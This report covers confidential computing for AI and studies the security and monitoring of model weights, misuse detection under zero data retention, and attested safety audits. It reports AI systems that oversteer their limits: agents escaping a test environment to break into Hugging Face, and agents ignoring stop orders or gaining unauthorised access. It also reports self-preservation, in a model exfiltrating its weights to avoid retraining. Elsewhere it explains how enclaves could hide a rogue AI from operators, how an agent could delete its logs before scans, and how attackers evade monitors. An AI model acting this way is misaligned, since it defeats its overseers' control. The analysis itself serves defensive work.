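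In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found that about 1,200 agents shared information over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the activity involving Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, six days after it ended. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive, and OpenAI contained them after it found out. This fits METR's assessment fairly well, though the delay is concerning.

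### What an enclave would add

Air and colleagues' agents spread without any enclave, and the published accounts of the OpenAI incident do not mention one. So an enclave is not required, though it might still help an AI that rented its own server.

Sealed hardware would help a rogue AI mainly by hiding it from an operator who has become suspicious. On an ordinary machine, the operator could look in memory and recognise a stolen model. If the memory were encrypted, the operator would have only signals visible from outside, which rarely single out a rogue model. An enclave would also stop the operator or the police from copying the private key to the AI's wallet out of memory and seizing its funds.

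Attestation would be less useful to an AI in hiding. It could persuade a business partner that no human can interfere with the agent, as in the tee_hee_he experiment, but the partner would need to read the code to know what the attested hash means. To gain this kind of trust, the agent would have to publish its code, which would reveal what it is.

An enclave does not protect an agent from shutdown, because the operator can stop the machine without decrypting anything. Sealed keys can also make a shutdown more damaging to the agent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key might exist only in the encrypted memory of a running enclave. If the operator cuts the power, the agent loses that key and access to the wallet or account it controlled. The agent could keep a copy elsewhere, but the key would then be only as secure as the place holding the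 copy.

The operator would have trouble knowing which machine to stop. If it suspected a few hundred encrypted servers, it could turn them all off, but that would cut off hundreds of innocent customers. After the July incident, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that the act would require AI companies to create a single point from which they could shut their AI down. Such a switch could work on a developer's own computers, but it would not reach a copy on somebody else's server, encrypted or not.

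A rogue AI also has other places to run. Cloud companies rarely look inside customers' machines even when they can, so an ordinary account in good standing already offers a lot of privacy. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools now run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company is watching. Gomes also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. A host who bought smuggled chips is unlikely to report a strange workload to the authorities.

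An enclave would help a rogue AI even less on a hacked server. If the victim already used a confidential virtual machine, it would hide an intruder inside it from the cloud operator, but the victim could still find the intruder.

The enclave therefore makes a difference only in a rather narrow case, when an AI rents a machine from a competent and honest operator that becomes suspicious and would have looked inside if it could. The case matters because such operators run much of the world's best AI hardware, but an AI that avoided them would lose little by doing without encryption.

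### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Key release uses the same hardware to keep weights away from unapproved machines. In the hospital example, the model owner's key server sent the decryption key only after checking the enclave's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common version in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the first.

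To load the model, the enclave sends its attestation and the encrypted first key to the service, which returns the key in a form only this enclave can open. The developer can keep the weights file in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief who copied it would get only ciphertext.

Key release also obstructs a model that tries to copy itself. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models could copy their own weights because the file was on the same machine as the agent. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, which the agent couldn't reach. An agent that works inside an AI company might well reach those servers, but key release would leave it with only an encrypted file.

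Some evidence suggests that models would try to take their own weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model took its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

The strength of the arrangement depends on where the key service runs.

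| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | May have built-in support for checking enclaves | An intruder with an administrator's account can rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own server | A cloud administrator cannot change the rules | The developer has to build secure key storage and check attestations without mistakes |
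| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve when the enclave stops |

RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require the last option. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend that the developer log every decryption, so that it can trace an illicit one. For the riskiest models, they add that the developer can keep the key service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights. An agent that found a way to request the key at any other time would then get no reply.

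### Limiting the number of copies

Key release controls which software may load a model, but by itself it does not limit how many machines run that software. Two enclaves running the same program produce the same measurement, so a key server that checked only the measurement would release the key to any number of copies.

Gomes lists single-instance enforcement as a safeguard against covert large-scale deployment. It would prevent a protected program from running more than once at the same time. A key server could do something similar by recording which chip received the key and refusing a second request while the first copy is still running. A developer that serves millions of users needs many copies, so it would set a higher limit.

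The server cannot take a key back once the enclave has it. The enclave's software would therefore have to request permission again at regular intervals and erase the weights if it received none. Attestation makes this rule enforceable because the server can check that the software contains the rule before releasing the key. However, a failure of the key server would also stop legitimate copies.

Others want to build the protection into dedicated hardware. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security work mattered most. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells AI security services, helped design the study, though the project went through independent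 review at RAND. The ranking reflects what these experts want, and the weight module still has to be designed and built.

### Where the protection ends

The enclave has to decrypt the weights to use them, so its software must not leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the computers on which developers build this software are an extremely attractive target, since an attacker there could add malicious code before anyone measures the program. The attacker could be an AI. METR found that agents already do significant engineering work at AI companies. An agent that could change the enclave's code or the key service's rules without careful human review could defeat the protections on the weights.

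Unencrypted copies are another weak point. A developer that trains a model outside an enclave has the plain weights on its own storage when training ends, and can destroy them once it has made an encrypted version. Training inside enclaves would prevent even the developer's own staff from ever having direct access to the weights, but today's enclaves are poorly suited to training runs on thousands of GPUs. Most developers of frontier models therefore have to rely on destroying the plain copies, and a forgotten backup would be easier to steal than anything behind the key service.

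Key release also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on the machines where it is approved to run. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the July agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. They did not need to copy any weights to do it. Even if OpenAI had protected its models with key release, an approved machine would still have received the key.

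An AI that cannot get its own weights could install a different model instead. Opus 4.6 did this on the researchers' instructions, setting up a Qwen model that anyone can download.

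## Finding misuse across many sessions when staff may not read them

A company that serves its own AI model can see much more than a cloud operator with an encrypted tenant. Its servers handle every prompt and response, so its software can check each one for signs of misuse. However, providers have promised many business customers zero data retention, which means they keep no prompts or responses after processing a request. The software can still check each prompt and response, but it cannot compare them with earlier ones. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether checking each exchange on its own is enough for their most capable models.

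OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that OpenAI's staff cannot review the content and that OpenAI does not train on it unless the customer agrees. Customers need approval for this treatment. For other businesses that build on its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. If OpenAI's classifier flags an image as apparent child sexual abuse material, which the law requires providers to report, the company keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

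### What a check on one request misses

An attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Security staff ask such questions all the time, but together the two conversations might be preparation for a break-in.

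An invented example shows how much evidence an account's history can add. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, and that an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds to 2 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. Each further question doubles the odds again if it is independent evidence. After 20 questions the odds have grown about a million times (2²⁰), to roughly ten to one that the user is planning an attack. Software that keeps no record of earlier requests never gets past 2 in 100,000. Real questions from one person overlap, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

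If the attacker spreads the 20 questions evenly over four accounts, each account reaches only 32 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3,000, so the software has to link accounts as well as sessions.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved passwords and access keys stolen from business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time. They may differ from the real customer's usual requests, but the provider can only notice that if it has a record of the customer's normal use.

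An AI agent can also go wrong over time without any human attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Its next request might be a routine command to edit a file. If the program resends earlier messages with each request, as programs often do, a check of that request alone could still find the instruction to stop. But long-running agents shorten their histories and hand work to other agents, and the instruction can get lost. The danger is real. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

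A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of earlier activity, according to Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could store a summary or a score instead of the full text, but an investigator would then have less evidence.

The logic is convincing, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much misuse single-request checks miss. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not justified choosing 30 days in particular. A 30-day window would still slow a patient attacker, who would need about 19 months to ask 20 questions without any two falling in the same window.

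### How the dispute developed

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic applied a new retention rule to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Under the rule, described in *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. The rule applies wherever customers buy the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Older Claude models kept their existing settings. Anthropic has since extended the rule to each successor, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

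In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

Banks, hospitals and law firms had practical objections. According to Anthropic, a company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Regulations can also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Many of these organizations accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but wanted their own staff to do it.

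By mid-September, several large technology and defence companies had restricted their use of Anthropic's models or demanded better terms. Global Security Mag reports that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, pressed for irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's latest model to its own customers. NVIDIA limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

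Security specialists disagreed about whether such reactions were reasonable. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that they resembled the early alarm about cloud storage, and that keeping logs is a basic part of security. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security firm Xcape, worried that thousands of mundane interactions could together reveal extremely sensitive facts about a company. His worry follows from the same reasoning as Anthropic's rule, since a month of prompts that could expose a planned attack could also expose a planned merger.

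OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the automated systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI's staff do not get access to the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

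OpenAI was promising customers more privacy just as it had to show that it could keep its models under control. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that a day earlier, following the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had announced it was halting development of its most powerful unreleased models for a little over two weeks.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working with more than 100 customers on the design. The system still requires 30 days of history, but the customer can keep it in its own cloud account. Automated systems search a rolling window of this history for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers choose separately whether to own the storage, whether to manage the encryption keys and whether to exclude human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't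 charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

While they waited, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic continued to run real-time checks on their traffic and reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement. This was still a considerable concession, because Anthropic had called retention essential in August.

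An early version of the safeguards followed on 23 November. Metz describes it in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, with details from Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's scanning software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation, and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the content. The September announcement had mentioned only the alert to the customer. Without the second alert, Anthropic might never learn that a customer was misusing its model.

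Two days later, OpenAI said that it had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them, so OpenAI cannot read them at any stage. OpenAI had introduced the idea at its developer conference on 29 September as part of a package called Private Intelligence, which also includes Private Safety Processing. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the customers, the price or a launch date.

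### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts

By November, OpenAI offered Private Safety Processing in two forms. In the first, which keeps the zero-data-retention promise, the customer sets up its own storage. The second, called Private Retention, applies when OpenAI decides not to let a particular customer use a model with zero data retention. OpenAI then keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. The documentation for one OpenAI service adds that the company may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

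| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview |
| Where the analysis runs | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
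| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | Customer, with details; Anthropic, without content | Customer, in full; OpenAI, category and severity | Customer, in full; OpenAI, category and severity |
| Who may read the content | Anthropic's staff in some cases | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | As before, and OpenAI's if the law requires it |

According to Gogia in CBINEWS, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case records with the customer. Anthropic has since largely adopted OpenAI's position for customers who choose Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. For these customers, the June rule now requires only that 30 days of history be kept somewhere.

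Under a policy called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. Zero data retention is therefore a conditional promise, which helps explain why Palantir wanted an irrevocable one.

### What enforces each promise

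Customer-held keys protect the stored history, since someone at OpenAI or Anthropic who copied the files would have only ciphertext. But the scanning software has to read the text to find patterns in it, so the customer must allow the software to decrypt it. The customer then relies on that software to report nothing beyond a brief alert.

The keys also don't protect a prompt while the model is answering it. During that time, an insider with full control of an ordinary server could still copy the prompt. Internal access rules make this harder, but the customer can't check them from outside.

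Private Inference is meant to close this gap with an enclave. It is the only system in the dispute whose published description relies on confidential computing. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview mentions an enclave, so neither offers customers an attestation of which scanning program ran. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to one for details of Private Retention.

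Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has one structural protection, which is that the cloud provider runs the scanner. Anthropic could read the customer's history only with the provider's help or through a hidden function in its own software. This is better than a promise alone, but the customer still has to trust both companies. An attestation could let the customer check the program itself.

Other commitments depend on contracts alone. These include Anthropic's promises to delete data after the retention period and not to train on business data without permission, as well as any limits on what a provider does with an alert or on which new kinds of behaviour it later searches for.

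Private Inference makes monitoring harder. If OpenAI cannot read a prompt at any stage, the software that looks for misuse has to run inside the enclave or on the customer's own machines. OpenAI sells the two services as parts of one package but has not explained how they will work together. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Misuse detectors need frequent updates to keep up with attackers, but each update changes the scanner's measurement, so someone would have to decide whether to trust the new version.

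### Alerts to a customer who is the victim

Sending the alert to the customer works well when the customer's credentials have been stolen. For example, a bank can see that an employee's account was active while the employee was on holiday, and it can cancel the access key immediately. Its staff are also legally allowed to read the transcripts. An investigator at Anthropic would have to ask the bank about most of this anyway.

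The same is true of an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer. If an agent deletes a database, the customer knows whether anyone asked it to. The customer also controls the machines and accounts the agent uses, and can cut off the agent's access without waiting for the model's provider.

However, somebody has to read the alerts, and Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to provide the staff to do it. A large bank has a security team on duty at all hours, but a small company may not see a weekend alert until Monday. Even a well-equipped company can be slow, as OpenAI was in noticing the July break-in. Scanning only occasionally adds further delay, and an agent working at machine speed could do a lot of damage in that time.

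A capable agent with broad permissions could also delete the record of its own instructions before the next scan, because the history sits in the customer's cloud account and companies increasingly use agents to administer such accounts. Customers can prevent this by keeping the history in a separate account that no agent can reach, in storage that doesn't allow changes. Leaving this precaution to each customer would be unwise, because the customers most likely to give an agent too much access are also the most likely to forget it.

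### Alerts to a customer who is the wrongdoer

If the customer is planning the attack, the detailed alert goes to the attacker, who learns that the software has noticed something and can use the details to work out which requests to change. A patient attacker could also send test requests to learn what triggers an alert.

The provider sees only a category and a severity. OpenAI says it can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer, so it could suspend an account without reading anything. That would be hard to do fairly, because a company that tests its clients' defences sends many of the same requests as a criminal, and both might produce the same alert. To tell them apart, OpenAI depends on what the customer chooses to share, and a guilty customer can withhold the worst parts. The Indian Express observed in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle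 false alarms.

A dishonest customer could also edit the stored history. The provider could detect changed entries without keeping any content by recording a hash of each exchange when it happens and checking the stored copy against it later. It could also detect missing entries if its list of hashes were complete. Without such a check, a monitor that relies on the customer's copy cannot find misuse that the customer has removed from it. Neither company's announcement describes one.

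Separate storage also makes it harder to connect accounts that belong to different customers. Suppose 20 suspicious questions come from four companies with the same payment card. Anthropic can notice the connection when it holds everyone's history. If each company holds its own history under its own keys, a scan of one probably cannot draw on the other three. Anthropic could still compare alerts, but none of the four accounts would be suspicious enough to cause one. Anthropic originally argued for retention on the grounds that misuse spreads over sessions and accounts. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards preserves most of the ability to connect sessions, but perhaps not accounts at separate companies.

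OpenAI's Safety Retention policy partly solves this problem by allowing staff to read flagged content from a suspect customer. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. Although innocent customers would want that notice, it would also give a guilty customer a chance to stop the misuse.

Few wrongdoers would qualify for the private arrangements, which makes these weaknesses less serious. OpenAI approves customers individually for zero data retention, and Anthropic designed its safeguards with large, regulated businesses. A criminal with a new account, or an AI that bought access through a shell company, would more likely fall under the standard rules, under which the provider keeps a history. Axios reports that the scheme also excludes ordinary ChatGPT users, whose data settings remain unchanged. When an employee of an approved company misuses the model, the company's security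 team is usually the right one to notify, unless its managers are involved.

### Models that no provider monitors

All of these systems depend on a company that serves the model and agrees to monitor it. Someone who runs an openly available or stolen model on rented servers has no such provider. The tenant chooses the software, so there are no safety checks or records of past sessions unless the tenant adds them. If the server is an enclave, the cloud operator cannot read the prompts either.

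Retention rules may push some work onto self-hosted models. Strand advises companies with extremely sensitive data to run open models on their own infrastructure, and NVIDIA already uses its Nemotron models for its proprietary projects. Protecting sensitive data is a legitimate reason to leave a monitored service, but a wrongdoer can make the same move. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs expects most ordinary companies to accept retention. He told Global Security Mag that those who insist on zero retention will probably get stuck with older models, and that the rest will gradually get used to a 30-day window.

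An attacker could split a task between two models, using a monitored frontier model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts, such as explaining how a piece of software works, and an open model on a rented server for the parts that would cause an alert. The frontier model provider's history would then contain only the innocent-looking parts, no matter how long it was kept or who held the keys.

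## Proving that an AI service enforces its safety rules without showing user data

A tenant who runs a model in an enclave can build the missing safety checks into the enclave's software, so that the measurement covers them along with the rest of the program. A verifier can read the code once and use attestation to confirm that the server is running it, without seeing any prompts. Gloria Z favours this approach because it regulates how a service handles requests, so nobody has to collect what people write.

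For every request to such a service, the software would first check that the sender may use the model. It can do this without learning the sender's name, for example by requiring a signature from a separate authorisation service. For an age limit, the sender could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement such as "this person is over 18" is true and reveals nothing else. A filter would then check the prompt, the model would answer, and a filter would check the answer. Finally, the software would log the time, the model, the amount of computing and the filter's result, but none of the text.

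The operator must not be able to rewrite this log later. One way to prevent that is to chain the entries together with a hash function H:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Each value depends on all the entries before it. If the enclave signs the newest value every few minutes and sends it to a public log, anyone who later changes or removes an entry will get values that no longer match the published ones. The operator can still cut the enclave's connection, but that leaves a visible gap in the public log.

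Gloria Z would send flagged conversations to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do by following its own attested rules. No human would read even the flagged conversations. But a customer blocked by mistake would have trouble finding anyone who could look at the evidence.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a prototype that applies the idea to AI agents. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's hardware privilege levels to keep them from tampering with the software that supervises them. When an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, this software checks the action against a written policy, allows or blocks it, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log. In tests, the policies stopped a range of known attacks against agents' tools, and Omega performed about as well as an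 unprotected system. However, Omega's policies come from users and agent developers. Enforcing a legal requirement would require putting the regulator's policy in the measured platform, where neither group could change it.

### Auditing one service

Suppose a company serves an open model from one encrypted server, and the law requires it to filter out instructions for making weapons. An auditor working for the regulator could proceed like this:

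1. **Source code.** The company hands over the code of everything that will run in the enclave. The auditor checks that every path from prompt to answer passes through the filter and that no other part can send data out. The auditor also checks that remote login is off, because an administrator who could log in could change the program after the chip had measured it.
2. **Reproducible build.** The auditor compiles the code, with every outside component fixed by its hash, and gets a disk image identical to the company's.
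3. **Expected hash.** From that image the auditor calculates the measurement that the chip should report, and publishes it as an approved value.
4. **Hash of the weights.** The image includes the hash of the approved weights. At startup the software hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the result differs.
5. **Public log of releases.** The company enters each release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit. Users' software connects only to releases in the log, so the company cannot quietly give one user a special version.
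6. **Fresh attestation.** The auditor requests an attestation with a new nonce, then compares the measurement with the approved value and the firmware with the list of versions known to be insecure.

The auditor repeats the last step at unannounced times, and the earlier steps whenever the company releases new software.

Each step can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Gloria Z warns that a carelessly designed hash of the weights could give two quite different models the same value, for instance if the software calculates it before converting the weights to another number format. The chip maker's firmware is closed, so the auditor has to trust it. But every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot alter it for one victim.

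Most of the effort goes into reading the code, because attestation takes little time. The prototype in *OpenPcc* reuses signed attestations for a while, so they add only a few milliseconds per request. *OpenPcc* also compares the designs of Apple, Google and Anthropic and finds that outsiders cannot rebuild any of them from source, so none would pass step 2. Apple publishes its programs and part of the code, while Google and Anthropic publish neither. Where exact rebuilding is impossible, a service such as GitHub can compile the program and sign a statement of which code it used, but the auditor then has to trust that service as well.

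### Attestation as a condition of hosting

A cloud operator can enforce such an audit without reading any memory, because it controls the network and the power supply. Its contract could require an encrypted AI server to pass a check before getting an internet connection. At startup, the server could reach only the operator's verification service, which would request an attestation and compare its measurements with the approved list. If the measurements were on the list, the operator would open the connection. It would repeat the check about every hour to catch a tenant who had restarted the machine with different software.

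The operator would also need a record of which chip is in which machine. Without one, a tenant could run forbidden software and forward attestations from a compliant server elsewhere.

With this rule, the cloud company could tell the regulator which program and weights its tenant had started, but it still could not read any prompts. Applying the rule to every enclave would be too broad, since banks and hospitals use confidential virtual machines for databases unrelated to AI. An operator could limit it to servers with enough GPU memory for a capable model. The rule would suit finished services much better than research, because researchers may change their code many times a day, too often for auditors to keep up. Researchers could instead use unencrypted machines or accept a closer identity check.

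A tenant who disliked the rule could move to an operator that doesn't have it, as with identity checks. The rule also depends on the operator being honest, because a dishonest operator could start a second, undeclared virtual machine beside the approved one.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's private AI service

Meta's Private Processing is a good test of how hard such an audit is in practice. It summarises WhatsApp messages inside enclaves built from AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Before launch, Meta hired outside security firms to look for flaws that could expose users' messages. Their findings also apply to safety rules, because an insider who can run hidden code in an enclave could also switch off a safety filter.

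Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in a 12-week review, including eight of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them in detail.

The measurement was incomplete in two places. After the chip measured the software, the system loaded a configuration file that could set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. A malicious employee could have used it to copy every message to another server, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta now restricts what these variables may contain and rejects the dangerous ones.

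The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

Another flaw was that the system checked whether AMD's firmware was up to date by using the version number that the firmware itself reported. Compromised old firmware could report a newer number. WhatsApp now takes the version from a certificate that AMD has signed.

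The attestations lacked a freshness check because they contained no random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could keep its attestation and encryption keys, then use them to set up a fake server anywhere and pass it off as a genuine enclave indefinitely. Meta now includes in each attestation a random number that the phone sends when it connects.

Meta has only partly solved the problem of reproducible builds, so outsiders still cannot confirm that the enclaves run the code they have read. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a separate review, explains that the internet company Cloudflare keeps a public log of the enclave images that Meta signs, so Meta could not secretly send one user to a special version. But the log would not reveal a back door in the version that everyone gets.

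Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and published its reasons. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as implementation mistakes rather than problems with the idea of enclaves, and expects other companies to make the same ones. An operator that accepts tenants because their software matches an expected hash should therefore also ask who has tried to break that software.

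Some designs try to prevent incomplete measurement. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI, includes the hash of a configuration file in what the chip measures. A small program runs first, enforces that configuration, and checks the attached GPUs. This extends the launch measurement to settings that take effect later, but someone who broke into the operating system afterwards could still make changes.

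### Trials with secret models and secret tests

Reading a filter's code doesn't show how well the filter works, so an auditor also has to test the service. If the company sees the test questions, it can train its model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. The company also doesn't want to give its weights to the auditor. An enclave can in principle run the test without revealing the questions to the company or the weights to the auditor.

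In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each side first published a mock version of its secret, so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the original. Both sides then read and approved the code and could check the enclave's attestation. The encrypted model and questions went to an enclave with an H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

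GPT-2, a small model that has long been public, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a joint computation, but neither had to trust it with anything valuable.

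In April, Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that the pilot's approach could already work at scale for commercial models, though perhaps not for secrets that a great power would try hard to steal. Four months later, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave on Google's cloud, and AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and similar dangers. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the unreleased part of a benchmark by MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

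OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the milestone that the 2024 pilot did not reach. It was still some way from a full audit. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report three gaps:

- Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code. The planned solution was to let a company black out secret parts of its code while software checks that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering for this project.
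- Nobody outside Google can exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because they need Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote code that outsiders could not inspect and took part in the verification. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The prompts were probably much less likely to leak accidentally into training data than on an ordinary server, but the evaluators still had to trust Google not to cheat. The test also used a single GPU and a small model, so it only partly supports Harack's claim about scale. More trials are likely, since the US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and hopes to base voluntary standards on them.

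A good test result helps users only if the company serves the model that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the result to the model being served. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Another enclave later serves the model to users. It loads only weights with the same hash, and signs every answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

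The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced fewer than two tokens per second. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU. GPUs with confidential computing would remove most of this extra cost.

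Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their design allows a company to audit a compressed copy and treat the result as a valid approximation for the full model. The attestation proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike, so a careful verifier would insist on testing the version that users get.

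### Proofs that do not rely on a chip maker

Cryptography offers two ways to avoid trusting chipmakers. Homomorphic encryption keeps prompts encrypted throughout. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that a particular model and filter produced an answer without revealing the weights or the prompt to the verifier.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
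| Can the server's owner read the prompt? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it show which program ran? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Must users trust a chip maker? | Yes | No | No |
| Cost for a language model | About 3% slower with tuned software | Slower by several orders of magnitude | About 0.2 tokens per second |
| Maturity | On sale | Research, on small models | Research |

At 0.2 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about 42 minutes. The ordinary GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison would take about two and a half seconds, though for a different model. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters but gives no timings, which depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. Ansari classes these proofs among technologies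 that need roughly five to ten more years of research.

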